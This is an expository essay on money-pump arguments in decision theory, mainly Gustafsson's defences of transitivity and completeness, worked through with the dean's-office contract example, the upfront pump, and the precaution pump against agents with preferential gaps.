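# Money pumps and resource waste as tests of preference coherence

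## What is a money pump, and what is it meant to test?

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent, by its own preferences, to pay for something it could have kept for free. The agent may be a person, a firm, a committee or a machine. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, use money pumps to defend rules of consistency for preferences. They count it as evidence for a rule if an agent that breaks the rule would, in some possible series of trades, hand over money for nothing. The money-pump argument is that if such a series is possible, the agent's preferences are irrational or will not persist.

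The best-known example is set in a dean's office in 1955. As Gustafsson (2022) tells it in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the dean has three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500 and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate holds A. He prefers C to A because C pays a lot more, but he prefers B to C and A to B because in each case the higher rank is worth more to him than the extra $500. The dean offers him C in exchange for A and $20, and he accepts. He then pays another $20 to trade C for B, and a further $20 to trade B for A. He now holds the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean is about to offer him C again.

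The story first appeared in a slightly different form in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), who credited the inspiration to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Their candidate, Mr. S., pays $25 to move from the assistant to the associate professorship and $25 more to become a full professor. The story ends when the department head offers him the assistant professorship again. Before telling it, they make a simpler objection. A rational choice picks an option to which the agent prefers no other, and Mr. S. cannot make one because, whichever job he takes, he prefers another. Gustafsson thinks it unclear whether they meant to show a sure loss. He traces the standard version, in which the agent keeps paying to trade until it is back where it started, to the psychologist Ward Edwards and colleagues, among others, in 1965.

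The dean needs the candidate's preferences to form a circle, and he needs each one to be strong enough that a candidate who prefers C to A will pay at least a tiny sum to get C. Otherwise the candidate could escape by never paying for anything. Money is used here for convenience. Time or comfort would work as well, provided the agent cares about it.

People can have cyclic preferences without being confused. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when she tastes no difference. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers the sweeter cup. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Someone who compares options on three criteria and prefers whichever is better on at least two of them can also end up with cyclic preferences.

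### Preference, indifference and gaps

The basic relation is "at least as high as". An agent strictly prefers A to B when it ranks A at least as high as B but not B at least as high as A, as the candidate does with the full and the associate professorship. It is indifferent when it ranks each at least as high as the other, as most people do with two identical banknotes. It has a preferential gap when it ranks neither at least as high as the other, as may be true of a person torn between caring for his mother and fighting for his country.

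An observer of a single choice cannot tell indifference from a gap in preferences, since in both cases the agent may pick either option. The observer can separate them by making one option slightly better or worse. If an agent is choosing between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills, adding a bill to the first pot will make the agent want the first, and removing a bill from it will make the agent want the second. Any small change decides the choice, so the agent was indifferent. If the choice is instead between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may well leave the agent as undecided as before, in which case the agent has a gap.

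Decision theorists call the egg plus a dollar a sweetened option, A+, and the egg less a dollar a soured option, A−. The gain or loss must be certain and concern something the agent cares about. Gustafsson stipulates that some souring leaves a gap open, since otherwise a gap would be no different in practice from indifference. He also distinguishes a gap from a comparison the agent has not yet made. He points out that a calculator does not store every sum in advance, and an agent likewise needs only a way to rank options when the question comes up. The agent has a gap if, after comparing two options, it would still rank neither at least as high as the other.

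A few more terms recur throughout the subject:

- A cycle is a set of strict preferences that runs in a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A in the dean's office.
- A lottery attaches a probability to each possible outcome, for instance a coin toss between contract A and contract C. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with probability one.
- A dominated strategy is a plan that is worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Accepting all three of the dean's offers is one, since walking away yields the same contract and $60 more.

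### The four axioms of expected utility

Money-pump arguments usually serve to defend expected utility theory. On this theory, an agent's preferences among lotteries fit a single utility function u, which gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of a lottery X is the probability-weighted average of those numbers, Σ p(o) × u(o), summed over the outcomes o. The agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when X has at least as much expected utility as Y.

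Davidson and colleagues showed why ranking outcomes is not enough to guide a choice when the outcomes are uncertain. A congressman has introduced a bill for federal aid to schools, with a clause that denies money to districts practising racial discrimination. He would most like the full bill to pass, next the bill without the clause, and least of all defeat. The full bill has a one-in-three chance of passing, while the weakened bill is practically certain to pass. His ranking does not tell him which version to press for. If the full bill has utility 1 and defeat has utility 0, pressing for the full bill has an expected utility of 1/3, so he should do so only if the weakened bill has a utility below 1/3.

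An agent fits this description if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one of them at least as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: if it strictly prefers X to Y, it still does so when the same chance of the same third lottery Z replaces part of each.
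- Continuity: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

Transitivity rules out more than cycles of strict preference. Suppose the coffee drinker stops worrying about her sugar intake and cares only about taste. She is now indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, yet still prefers three to one. Her preferences violate transitivity even though they contain no such cycle.

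Completeness has always seemed the least secure of the four axioms. Davidson and colleagues asked whether it made sense to rank the Venus de Milo against *Don Giovanni*. They replied that their version of the axiom covered only the options in a given set, so incomparable things could be left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many think rationality governs the judgements an agent holds but does not require a judgement on every pair of options. It adds that most decision theorists require only that an agent be able to fill in its missing preferences without violating the other requirements. Gustafsson goes further and argues that rationality requires completeness itself. He claims to have compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and a nearly compelling one for continuity, though whether the arguments about risk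 succeed is a separate dispute.

### What counts as a loss

Writers use "exploited", "dominated" and "worse off" interchangeably, but the differences matter. In the dean's office, a trader profits. The candidate also ends with A− when he could have kept A by refusing every offer. Gustafsson's central premise concerns only this kind of loss. It states that a rational agent that knows the whole series of offers in advance does not pay for what it could keep by walking away. He includes the condition about knowledge because anyone can lose money to a trader who knows more, even if there is nothing wrong with their preferences.

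An agent can also follow a dominated plan without anyone reliably gaining from it. In one of Gustafsson's examples, adapted here to the three contracts, the candidate may open one of three envelopes, whose contents he knows. The first offers a choice between A for a fee and B for free, the second between B for a fee and C for free, and the third between C for a fee and A for free. If the fee is small enough, he pays it whichever envelope he opens, although another envelope offers the same contract for free. But if he arrived with A, he may leave with C, which he prefers to A, and whoever set up the envelopes will have given up C in return for the fee. Gustafsson therefore thinks the result looks less irrational than what happens in the dean's office.

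The mildest case is a forgone gain, in which an agent keeps A when it could have had A+, a sure improvement. On a strict reading this is domination too, since A is worse than A+ in one respect and better in none, but the agent ends no worse off than it began. Gustafsson does not treat a forgone gain as a sign of irrationality in itself, because sometimes an agent cannot avoid one. Suppose a trader offers an agent A+ for A, then A++ for A+, and so on forever. The agent may stop at any point and keep its winnings, but if it never stops, it must return everything and pay a penalty. Wherever it stops, one more trade would have brought more money. Any agent that prefers more money to less therefore has to forgo some sure gain, and that preference is not irrational.

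The example shows that forgoing a gain is not always a fault. It doesn't settle whether an agent is at fault for turning down a free dollar when the offers end and it could have taken the best one.

### Rationality, prediction and measurement

Philosophers such as Gustafsson use money-pump arguments to draw conclusions about rationality. On this view, preferences are irrational if they would force an agent into an irrational choice in even one possible situation, because whether an agent is rational should not depend on its luck in the situations it meets. It therefore doesn't matter how likely the dean is to appear or how large his bribe is.

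David Lewis made the same point about the related Dutch book argument, and *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) extends it to money pumps. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, and an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can find every bet in such a set acceptable. Lewis observed that few swindlers offer Dutch books, and that anyone who sees such a swindler coming can refuse to deal with him. The problem is that the victim holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. Holding them, Lewis wrote, "may or may not be risky, but it is in any case irrational." Similarly, the dean's candidate would have refused to pay $60 outright to keep contract A, but he agrees to the same bargain in three instalments.

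The exact nature of the defect is open to argument. One answer is the first complaint against Mr. S., that an agent with cyclic preferences cannot make a choice it is content with. Levy objects that preferences between pairs need not carry over to a choice among three. He uses the philosopher John Broome's example of a traveller called Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering and home to Rome. But Maurice prefers mountaineering to home, because choosing home over the mountains would look cowardly. Offered all three, he can happily go to Rome.

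One may reply that Maurice's preferences are not cyclic, since staying at home like a coward and staying at home without cowardice are different outcomes. But with enough such distinctions, nobody's preferences would ever be cyclic. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. This seems sensible, but it means that we must decide which differences an agent may reasonably care about before we can say that the agent's preferences are cyclic.

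A forecaster instead uses the argument to predict what preferences agents will have. Agents that keep paying for nothing will lose out to competitors or be corrected by their designers, so the agents that remain should have consistent preferences. Some writers on artificial intelligence have made this prediction about advanced artificial agents. The pressure is weak if few of Lewis's swindlers exist or if their pumps cost agents only pennies. Forgone gains also matter, because an agent that never pays a swindler can still fall behind rivals that take the gains it passes up. And an agent may stop losing money without becoming consistent, by avoiding whoever offers the trades. Gustafsson is untroubled by the finding that people do not let themselves be pumped indefinitely, since someone who revises her preferences after a few losses has learned the lesson. The forecaster would still need to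 know whether she revised them or only stopped trading.

The same pattern can also be used to measure whether someone's preferences are consistent, with observed choices as the data. Davidson and colleagues noted that Mr. S. makes his three choices at different times, so each could come from a perfectly consistent ranking that he held for a moment and then dropped. They therefore preferred to treat preferences as lasting dispositions and choices as evidence of them. A circle in Mr. S.'s choices is then evidence that his preferences are inconsistent, unless it turns out that he changed his mind about the full and the assistant professorship after the first two choices.

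## Does an agent with cyclic preferences still lose if it can look ahead?

The dean's candidate loses his $60 because he never considers what the dean will offer next. He treats each offer as if it were the only decision he would ever make, which decision theorists call myopic choice. The standard version of the pump charges a fee only on the last trade, since one fee is enough to show the loss. The candidate starts with A, the full professorship. The dean offers him C for A, then B for C, and finally A− for B, where A− is the full professorship less $20. He prefers each contract to the one he holds at the time, so he accepts all three offers and ends with A−.

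The candidate can still lose money if he plans ahead without asking whether he will stick to his plan. Suppose he considers everything he could end up with (A, A−, B or C), picks a target and starts trading towards it. He can't simply pick his favourite, because for each of the four options there is another he prefers. Gustafsson therefore considers a more lenient rule, on which the candidate rejects an option only if some other option beats it and everything it beats. This rule excludes A−, because A beats both A− and B, the only option that A− beats. But the candidate may still aim for B. After he makes two trades to get it, the dean offers him A−. A is no longer available, so he takes A− and pays after all.

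Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that an agent with cyclic preferences need not keep trading. As Levy reports the objection, the agent may "get the drift" after a trade or two and refuse any more. Gustafsson's central premise requires the agent to know the whole series of trades from the start, so the agent can plan to avoid the loss even before the first trade.

### Looking ahead

He can do so by backward induction, which means predicting his later choices first and using those predictions to choose now. He begins with the third offer. If he held B, he would pay to swap it for A, because he prefers A− to B. He then considers the second offer. Accepting it would give him B and then A−, while refusing it would leave him with C. He prefers C to A, and presumably also to A−, so he would refuse. The first offer is therefore a choice between C and A. He accepts it, refuses the second and leaves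 with C, the assistant professorship, having paid nothing.

He has even gained by his own preferences, since he prefers C to A. He would have preferred B to C, and the dean did offer him B, but he knows he would not keep it.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, presents a pump that works on this candidate too. It has three rounds and depends on the dean being persistent. When the candidate refuses an offer, the dean repeats it in the next round, and when he accepts, the dean moves on to the next offer in the series. In the last round the candidate would accept any offer, because each one is for something he prefers to what he holds.

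If he accepts the first offer, he holds C in the second round. Accepting again would then get him B and then A−, while refusing would lead the dean to repeat the offer, and he would end with B. He prefers A− to B, so he would accept. If he refuses the first offer, he still holds A in the second round. Accepting would then lead to C and on to B, while refusing would lead only to C, so again he would accept. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to A− and refusing it leads to B, so he accepts all three offers and pays. He could avoid this in the standard pump by refusing, because a refusal ended the offers, but here the dean repeats any offer he refuses.

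This reasoning has a weakness that Ken Binmore and others have pointed out in backward induction generally. To answer the first offer, the candidate must predict what he would do after accepting it and after refusing it. If one of those answers is irrational, he has to predict how he would behave just after acting irrationally, and it isn't clear why he should expect to act rationally then. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) adds that acting irrationally might itself make him less rational, since it can become a bad habit.

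The doubt is enough to stop the pump. Suppose the candidate expects that if he accepted the first offer, he would blunder later and end up with C. Refusing would get him B, which he prefers to C, so he refuses. Given that expectation, accepting would be irrational, so he predicts a blunder only after a choice that was already irrational. The prediction is consistent, and his preferences don't rule it out.

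*A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty 2014) tries to construct a pump that works whatever the agent predicts about its later choices. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. It is offered a swap of an A for a C, then a C for a B, then a B for an A less a small fee. Each swap improves its holdings whatever it does about the other two, so it accepts all three and ends up with its original goods minus the fee. But the goods must come in units, and how much the agent wants another unit must not depend on how many it already has. Someone with two Cs and no A may well want the A back. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also doubt that the agent can treat the three swaps as independent, since making one could affect how rationally it handles the next.

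### Paying first

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid these difficulties by reversing the order of the offers. In their Upfront Money Pump the candidate again starts with A and knows what is coming:

1. The dean offers A− for A. In other words, he asks for $20 in return for nothing.
2. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B for A.
3. If he refuses again, the dean offers C for A. If he refuses that too, he keeps A.

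The offers stop as soon as the candidate accepts one. At the third offer, he would take C, which he prefers to A. At the second, he would therefore be choosing between B now and C later, and he would take B. At the first, he chooses between A− now and B later. He prefers A−, so he pays $20 to keep the contract he already holds.

He is in effect paying the dean, who gives up nothing in return, to keep himself from making a later trade. If he didn't pay, he would go on to swap the full professorship for the associate one, which he thinks is worse than losing $20.

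This version does not require the candidate to predict what he would do after an irrational choice. Suppose that he could rationally refuse both the first and the second offer. He would then still be rational at the third offer, so he could have counted on taking C. But then refusing the second offer meant giving up B for C, which he likes less, so that refusal was irrational after all. Therefore, if he could rationally refuse the first offer, he would go on to accept the second. He would then get B when he could have had A−, which he prefers, so refusing the first offer is irrational too. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also address the worry that accepting the first offer is irrational, which would leave him with no rational choice. They reply that accepting is perfectly sensible for someone who expects to end up with B otherwise.

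Rabinowicz had earlier come close to this result with a series of offers in which the agent forgoes a gain. The dean offers B for A, then C for B, then A+ for C, and any refusal ends the dealing. If the candidate prefers C even to A+, he would refuse the third offer. He would therefore refuse the second, since he prefers B to C, and the first, since he prefers A to B. He keeps A, although he could have had A+ by accepting every offer. He loses nothing he already had, and Rabinowicz still thought that real exploitation required a series open to the doubt about trust. The upfront version replaces the final bonus with an initial fee, so the agent pays instead of forgoing a gain.

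The payment can be large. Suppose that however much the candidate has already paid, he would always pay one more cent to move to an option he prefers. The dean can then prepare a very long series of offers: A for $1,000,000.02, B for a cent less, C for a cent less than that, and so on down to C for one cent. The candidate accepts the first offer by the same reasoning. Few real preferences would stay the same across a million dollars of payments, but Gustafsson's argument does not depend on the size of the loss.

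Some decision theorists, including Lara Buchak, question whether the candidate's choice is a mistake. They argue that he cannot secure A at the first offer, because he cannot make his later self turn down B and C. Given what he will do later, paying $20 is the best he can do. Gustafsson agrees that the choice looks rational given the candidate's preferences, but says he is criticizing the preferences themselves. The only reason the candidate cannot rely on his later self is that his preferences are cyclic.

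Brian Hedden defends the candidate by comparing him to two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so two rational players both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If this doesn't make either player irrational, perhaps a person whose earlier and later selves fail to cooperate isn't irrational either. Gustafsson answers that the two players want different things, while the candidate has the same preferences throughout. The candidate's later selves also know exactly what the earlier ones did, so they should have no trouble coordinating.

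### What the argument assumes

Apart from preferences that hold still and an agent that knows the whole series, Gustafsson's case against cycles needs six assumptions:

- Any strict preference is worth some small payment. This might fail for an agent that cares only about whole coins, if even the smallest coin is too much. Gustafsson's remedy is to charge the coin with some probability, so that the trader is not sure of getting paid but still risks nothing.
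- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free by walking away.
- The agent uses backward induction, at least at the points it can reach without choosing irrationally.
- Only what the agent can still reach from a choice point bears on what it is rational to choose there. This is separability, and *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, singles it out as a critical assumption that remains even when the agent looks ahead. Someone who keeps to an adopted plan against his present preference rejects it.
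- The series of offers is possible.
- If certain preferences would force an agent to be irrational in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

The candidate must also regard A− as the same outcome whether or not he could have kept A. Otherwise, he might prefer B to A− when he could have kept A without paying the fee.

### Rare pumps and impossible pumps

Richard Pettigrew has objected that an agent may think it unlikely to ever meet a money pump. The objection is stronger against the upfront version, which is a stranger situation than the original. The trader has to start by asking for money in return for nothing, and the agent has to be sure that particular offers will follow if it refuses.

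Under the last assumption, whether the candidate is rational does not depend on the odds. Derek Parfit pointed out that cyclic preferences may have good effects too, and John Halstead noted that bad practical results need not show irrationality. Gustafsson can grant both points because he does not claim that cyclic preferences are harmful on the whole.

If every set of preferences failed in some situation, the assumption would imply, implausibly, that nobody can be rational. Some critics think every set does fail. They describe infinite series of trades in which, they say, even an agent that maximises expected utility loses money. Gustafsson replies that such an agent avoids exploitation as long as it looks ahead. If he is wrong, the assumption would make the preferences he defends irrational along with the cyclic ones.

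The frequency and price of pumps still matter to a forecaster. One critic has suggested that if anyone could become an exploiter, competition would lower the price. Gustafsson replies that this would cut each exploiter's profit, but the victims would still lose their money. The argument about rationality doesn't establish how much they would lose, which is an empirical question.

In some cases it is harder to show that the pump is possible. Maurice, the traveller, prefers mountaineering to staying at home only because he fears looking cowardly. If we count staying at home instead of visiting Rome and staying at home instead of climbing as different outcomes, his preferences form a circle only if he also prefers climbing to staying at home instead of visiting Rome. No trader could offer him that choice, because if the alternative were climbing, he would be staying at home instead of climbing.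 Gustafsson replies that Maurice may reasonably care about cowardice but not about which alternatives he had, considered in themselves. The relevant outcome is then staying at home without being a coward, and Gustafsson thinks someone could face a choice between that and climbing.

A case from population ethics, which asks how to compare worlds that contain different people, is harder to settle. In the first of three worlds, many people have excellent lives. The second adds very many people whose lives are barely worth living, while the original people's lives stay just as good. The third contains the same people as the second, but all of their lives are barely worth living. These lives are slightly better than the worst lives in the second world, and total well-being is higher than in the second. Many people prefer the first world to the third, the third to the second, and the second to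 the first.

To pump someone with these preferences, a trader must be able to offer the second and third worlds at different points in the series, so the same additional people must be able to come into existence in more than one way. Some philosophers might deny that this is possible because they think a person could only have come from the exact chain of causes that produced them. Gustafsson rejects that view because he thinks that what is essential to a person should not depend on the direction of time, so if only one beginning were possible for each of us, only one death would be possible too, which he finds implausible. He may well be right, but the money-pump argument against preferences about who should exist still depends on a disputed claim about what makes someone the person they are.

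### Can the candidate regulate himself?

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed a rule of self-regulation that lets an agent keep cyclic preferences and still avoid the fee. The agent avoids, where it can, any option that might lead, through later permitted choices, to an outcome it would have rejected in a direct choice among everything available. In a direct choice among A, A−, B and C, the lenient rule from earlier excludes A−, so the self-regulating candidate refuses to pay at the first offer of the upfront pump. He takes B at the second offer and keeps his money.

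Gustafsson's main answer is that the proof above still applies, because the candidate prefers A− to B and knows he will take B if he refuses A−. Ahmed responds that such an agent avoids exploitation even if it is irrational. Gustafsson rightly calls this irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are rational. But for a forecaster, exploitation matters more than rationality, since an agent that follows the rule would not lose its money to this dean and would not have to give up its cyclic preferences.

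A more elaborate pump also works against the self-regulating agent. The candidate starts with a ticket in a draw with an equal chance of each of the three contracts. The dean offers to leave him alone, whatever he wins, for one small fee. If the candidate refuses, the draw goes ahead, and the dean then offers to exchange the contract the candidate has won for the one he prefers to it, for two fees. Two minus signs in the table stand for two fees.

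| | First result | Second result | Third result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every offer | A | B | C |
| Pay one fee before the draw | A− | B− | C− |
| Refuse at first, then exchange | C−− | A−− | B−− |

If the fees are small enough, the candidate will make the exchange whichever contract he wins. Refusing the first offer therefore leaves him with an equal chance of each contract less two fees, while accepting it leaves him with the same chances less one fee. In a direct choice, he would reject both in favour of the free ticket. But he cannot count on keeping the free ticket, and under his rule he must avoid rejected outcomes only where he can. He therefore accepts the first offer, paying one fee for a ticket he could have kept for nothing.

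This pump also assumes that the candidate prefers the free ticket to the same chances less two fees. That seems undeniable, and he does prefer to keep his own ticket if he compares the tickets by their overall chances. But whichever result comes up, he prefers the contract that the exchange gives him, so he prefers the exchange if he compares the tickets result by result. Gustafsson points out that these two methods of comparison together already rule out the candidate's preferences, so anyone who wanted to defend the cyclic preferences would have to reject one of the methods.

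### Longer cycles and indifference

The upfront pump extends to a cycle of any length. Suppose an agent prefers the first of a hundred options to the second, the second to the third, and so on, but prefers the hundredth to the first. It starts with the first option, and the trader asks for a small fee to leave it alone. If the agent refuses to pay, the trader offers to swap the first option for the second, then, if the agent declines, for the third, and so on up to the hundredth. The agent would accept the last offer because it prefers the hundredth option to the first. At the offer before that, it would take the ninety-ninth option because it prefers that to ending up with the hundredth. By the same reasoning, it would take the second option at the first offer. Refusing to pay would therefore leave it with the second option, so it prefers to pay and keep the first.

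The upfront pump as it stands does not work on the coffee drinker who cares only about taste. She prefers three lumps of sugar to one, but is indifferent between two lumps and either of the others. Suppose she has a cup with three lumps, and the trader asks for a fee, then offers one lump, then two. If she turns down the single lump, she will end up with either three lumps or two, and she likes both at least as much as one. She therefore turns it down and has no reason to pay the fee.

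Gustafsson first turns the agent's preferences into a strict cycle by attaching small prices. Suppose one lump is free, two lumps cost a cent and three lumps cost two cents. She prefers three lumps for two cents to one free lump, as long as the extra sweetness is worth that much to her. But she tastes no difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so she prefers one free lump to two for a cent, and two for a cent to three for two cents, because each saves her a cent. The upfront pump therefore works on her.

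The method assumes that when someone is indifferent between two things, a small charge on one of them makes her prefer the other. Gustafsson concedes that this assumption is a special case of transitivity, so someone who rejects transitivity may reject it too. For example, a person might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and remain indifferent when the Boston trip costs a dollar, even though she prefers a free Boston trip to one that costs a dollar. Gustafsson replies that this kind of indifference behaves like a preferential gap, and that a trader could exploit it with a pump designed for gaps.

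His second method does not assume that a small charge breaks indifference. Suppose the coffee drinker can have one of three tickets, and the roll of a die decides how many lumps of sugar she gets.

| | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ticket | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Second ticket | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Third ticket | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

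On a roll of 1 or 2, she prefers what the first ticket gives her to what the second gives her, and on any other roll she is indifferent between them. If she prefers any ticket that is at least as good as another on every roll and better on some, she prefers the first ticket to the second. By the same rule, she prefers the second to the third and the third to the first, so the upfront pump works on her preferences among tickets. But with a fair die, all three tickets give her the same chance of each cup. A critic who thinks only the chances matter would say she should be indifferent among the tickets, and would blame the rule she uses to compare them rather than her preferences among the cups.

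Gustafsson needs neither method for some preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. The trader asks the holder of A for a fee, then offers B, then C+, a slightly improved C, and finally C. At the last offer the agent might take C or keep A. It would accept C+, because refusing might leave it with C and could not bring anything it prefers to C+. Knowing this, it would accept B earlier, if the improvement to C is small enough. So it pays the fee at the start to avoid ending up with B. The argument assumes only that improving one of two equally ranked options does not make the agent like it less than the other. It doesn't work on the coffee drinker, because her cycle contains two indifferences. She might prefer an improved cup with two lumps to both of the others, and then she would hold out for it.

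Together these arguments cover every case in which an agent ranks each option in a series at least as high as the next but strictly prefers the last to the first. Walter Bossert, Yves Sprumont and Kotaro Suzumura have claimed that an agent avoids money pumps if and only if its preferences avoid this pattern. Gustafsson disagrees because he thinks a trader can also pump agents with preferential gaps. An agent may rank X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, yet have a gap between X and Z. This violates transitivity without forming a cycle, so Gustafsson's case for transitivity depends on his case for completeness.

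## Can an agent be pumped when it has no preference between two options?

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, the axiom that forbids preferential gaps. But many doubt this axiom. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann calling it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Aumann found it hard to accept even as an ideal. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Leonard Savage, Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler among the others who deny that rationality requires it.

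The usual defence of completeness is that people do eventually choose. A woman torn between the Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album will still take one if she can't have both. But she may have picked it arbitrarily, so her choice doesn't show that she ranked it at least as high as the other. Watching her choose repeatedly may not help either. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) treats completeness as the claim that a person's choices stay the same over time and under irrelevant changes, and points out that psychologists have found preferences to be unstable even over very short periods. A defender of completeness could call these reversals random noise around a complete ranking, but that is harder to maintain because choices also shift systematically with how an experimenter presents the options.

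One can also make completeness true by definition, as Savage did by using the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is complete because nobody strictly prefers each of two options to the other, but it treats a gap as indifference. The woman does not prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, and she does not prefer the album to the egg. If Savage's relation were transitive, she would not prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg, but she does. Anyone who insists that she is indifferent must therefore accept that her preferences violate transitivity. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out the conditions under which small changes of this kind reveal a gap. It concludes that such cases need not threaten rational choice, and that arguably they do so only if the agent's preferences are complete.

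Gaps can arise because the options are unclear or because comparing them takes too long. A group whose members can each veto a change may also have no preference between two options, even though every member has one. In Aumann's example, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely. She need not switch at an exact probability, and may instead have a gap between the cocoa and the lottery over a range of probabilities.

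### A pump that forces nobody

Suppose the woman owns the egg, A, and a dealer has the album, B. The dealer will offer her the album for the egg. If she accepts, he will offer her the egg back for the album and a dollar. Accepting both offers would leave her with A−, the egg and one dollar less. She knows about both offers from the start. She prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between the album and each of them. Ruth Chang described this pump in 1997, and Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump.

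She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so she may accept the first offer. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg less a dollar, so she may accept the second offer too. She has then paid a dollar for an egg she could have kept for free. But she could have refused either offer without going against any preference. If she had refused the first, she would still have the egg, and if she had refused only the second, she would have the album, which she doesn't consider worse than the egg.

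A pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step, as in the upfront pump against the dean's candidate. It is non-forcing if going along is never irrational but the agent could also rationally do otherwise at some step. Chang's pump appears to be non-forcing, at least if we look at each offer separately.

A non-forcing pump is a poor way to make money. Suppose the owner does not look ahead and settles each gap by tossing a fair coin. Half the time she refuses the first offer and nothing happens. A quarter of the time she takes the album and keeps it, so the dealer has only swapped one valuable for another, which may not benefit him. He gets his dollar only in the remaining quarter of cases. The owner would still lose money over time if she met many such dealers, but she could stop at any point without changing her preferences.

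### Why a cautious owner refuses

Gustafsson agrees that this pump fails, but he thinks it fails because accepting the first offer is irrational. He argues that an owner who accepts both offers has knowingly paid for what she could have kept for free, so the two choices together are irrational. If nothing is wrong with her beliefs or preferences, he says, at least one of the choices must be irrational on its own. Otherwise she would have broken a rule without doing anything wrong at any moment, and she could never have used the rule to avoid the loss.

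Rabinowicz has proposed a counterexample in which the owner is undecided between two complete rankings. One puts the album above the egg, and the other puts it below even the egg less a dollar. The first trade makes sense on the first ranking and the second trade makes sense on the second, yet both rankings put the egg above the egg less a dollar. Each trade therefore seems defensible, although making both is not. Gustafsson objects that this owner ignores the next offer. Rabinowicz suggested a version in which she looks ahead but wrongly expects to keep the album. Gustafsson replies that a rule against making both trades still gives her no guidance if it forbids neither one. This reply will persuade only those who think a rule of rationality must be able to guide an agent at some particular moment.

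Gustafsson argues that if one of the choices is irrational, it must be the first. By the second choice, the owner can no longer keep the egg for free. She can have only the album or the egg less a dollar, and she prefers neither to the other. Gustafsson rejects the suggestion that she should assume her first choice was rational and keep the album to make it so, on the grounds that the missed chance to keep the egg is now a sunk cost and only what she can still get should matter. The first choice is also the one she has reason to regret, since in making it she gave up something she prefers to what she ended up with.

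This still leaves the owner who accepts the first offer and then keeps the album. She has lost nothing she cares about, and Gustafsson once held that her first choice was rational. He now thinks it was irrational too. Whether a choice is rational can depend on what she believes she will do later, but not on what she actually does later. Accepting the first offer is irrational if she goes on to pay, so it must also be irrational if she doesn't.

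He also defends a more general rule of caution, under which an agent should refuse an option that might turn out worse than the alternative if the alternative could not turn out worse than that option. The rule covers only results that the agent could reach without choosing irrationally later. If the owner takes the album, she might end up with the egg less a dollar, which is worse than the egg, or with the album, which she does not prefer to the egg. So she should refuse the album, which prevents Chang's pump from working.

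She may not need to be so careful if she knows that she keeps what she is holding whenever she has no preference. She would then be certain to keep the album if she accepted the first offer. Gustafsson replies that he assumes nothing about what she expects to do, so his argument still applies to her. But he accepts that it would fail if having such a rule made it irrational for her to break the rule at the second offer.

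### A pump that exploits caution

A different series of offers, which Gustafsson calls the Precaution Money Pump, makes the cautious owner pay. She again starts with the egg and knows what offers are coming. The offers stop as soon as she accepts one.

1. The dealer asks for a dollar to leave her alone.
2. If she refuses, he asks for two dollars to leave her alone.
3. If she refuses again, he offers her the album for the egg.
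4. If she refuses that too, he offers her the album for the egg and a dollar. If she turns this down, she keeps the egg for free.

We assume her gap is wide enough that a dollar or two would not settle the choice between the egg and the album. She works backwards from the fourth offer.

| Offer | If she accepts | What she expects if she refuses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | album less $1 | egg | either |
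| Third | album | egg, or album less $1 | accepts |
| Second | egg less $2 | album | either |
| First | egg less $1 | egg less $2, or album | accepts |

At the fourth offer, she has no preference between the egg and the album less a dollar, so she might choose either. If she refused the free album at the third offer, she might then pay a dollar for it, and at best she would get the egg, which she does not prefer to the album. She would therefore accept the third offer. This means that at the second offer she is in effect choosing between the egg less two dollars and the album. She has no preference between those, so again she might choose either.

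When the dealer makes his first offer, she can have the egg less a dollar for certain. If she refuses, she might end up paying two dollars, or with the album, which she doesn't prefer to the egg less a dollar. Out of caution, she pays a dollar to keep the egg, although she would have kept it for nothing by refusing all four offers.

This pump is forcing, given the rule of caution. It also protects the dealer, who collects a dollar at the start and never has to give up the album. Gustafsson adds that, if the owner's preferences stayed the same throughout, a dealer could demand a large sum by threatening a long sequence of such pumps, each for slightly smaller payments.

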